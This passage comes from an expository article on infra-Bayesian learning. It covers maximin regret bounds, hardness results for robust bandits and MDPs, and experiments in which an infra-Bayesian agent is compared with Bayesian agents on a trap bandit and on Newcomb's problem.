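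There are only about $\ln K$ enlargements. Each block of rounds between enlargements adds about $\lambda$ to the regret, and each round adds a further $1/\lambda$, so the total is about $\lambda\ln K+K/\lambda$. Choosing $\lambda=\sqrt K$ gives regret of order $\sqrt K$, up to logarithms, which is optimal. An earlier version by Kosoy and Pathak used blocks of fixed length and had regret of order $K^{2/3}$. The AI model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved this to $\sqrt K$.

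The learner's running time also depends on the shape of the sets. The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes lie in a simplex instead of a ball, if the arms lie in a general polytope, or if the equations can also include products of the arm and the outcome. In all three cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the learner knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem where finding the best arm is easy but learning is hard. With finitely many arms, these difficulties disappear because an adversarial bandit algorithm such as Exp3 has low hindsight regret and therefore low maximin regret.

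For robust MDPs, V-OL is a polynomial-time learner with sublinear maximin regret. It is still unknown whether one can achieve regret of order $\sqrt K$ with polynomial dependence on $H$, $n$ and $A$. Liu and colleagues listed this as an open problem in November 2026, and Kosoy and Pathak suggest trying their techniques on Appel and Kosoy's setting. Robust value iteration makes planning easy for many uncertainty sets, but that doesn't guarantee that learning is easy.

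### An infra-Bayesian agent in practice

In each round, the agent that Aryal and colleagues built in 2026 computes the worst-case value of every policy on a finite list, which can include randomised policies. It follows the policy with the highest worst-case value, then applies the infra-Bayesian update. It doesn't use any of the regret-minimising algorithms above. When given a single ordinary prior, it made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent.

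In the two-armed test above, it always pulled arm 2. The Bayesian agents with higher worst-case regret started out certain of one corner of the permitted range. Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the range would also have chosen arm 2.

Aryal and colleagues' "trap bandit" is a more informative test. One of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent puts safe and risky worlds into one set without assigning them probabilities, but has an ordinary prior over which arm is which. They compared it with a greedy Bayesian agent, which maximises its expected reward, and with Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs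 and acts as if it were true.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior probability of a risky world | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 610 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 28.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 595 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 0% |
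| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did much better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior and no better than one with the right prior. When almost all worlds were safe, it did far worse. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 such pulls. The agent learned which arm gave a reward more often, then avoided that arm in case it was the trap. It couldn't become confident that the world was safe, because its only hypothesis included the risk. Separate hypotheses for safe and risky worlds would have let it weigh the risk, but it would then have needed a prior over them, which could also be wrong.

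Aryal and colleagues also tested Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor. The open box held $1 and the closed box held either $0 or $10. If the predictor is right with probability $a$, taking only the closed box earns $10a$ on average and taking both earns $1+10(1-a)$, so taking one box is better when $a$ is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly on both sides of this threshold. It was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so the test involved neither learning nor a worst case.

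The agent works only with small sets of hypotheses, and its regret still grows linearly with the number of rounds. Because the problem has no states, the agent only has to store how often it pulled each arm and how often that arm gave a reward, whereas in an MDP it would have to plan over sequences of actions. Aryal and colleagues list multi-step problems as future work.
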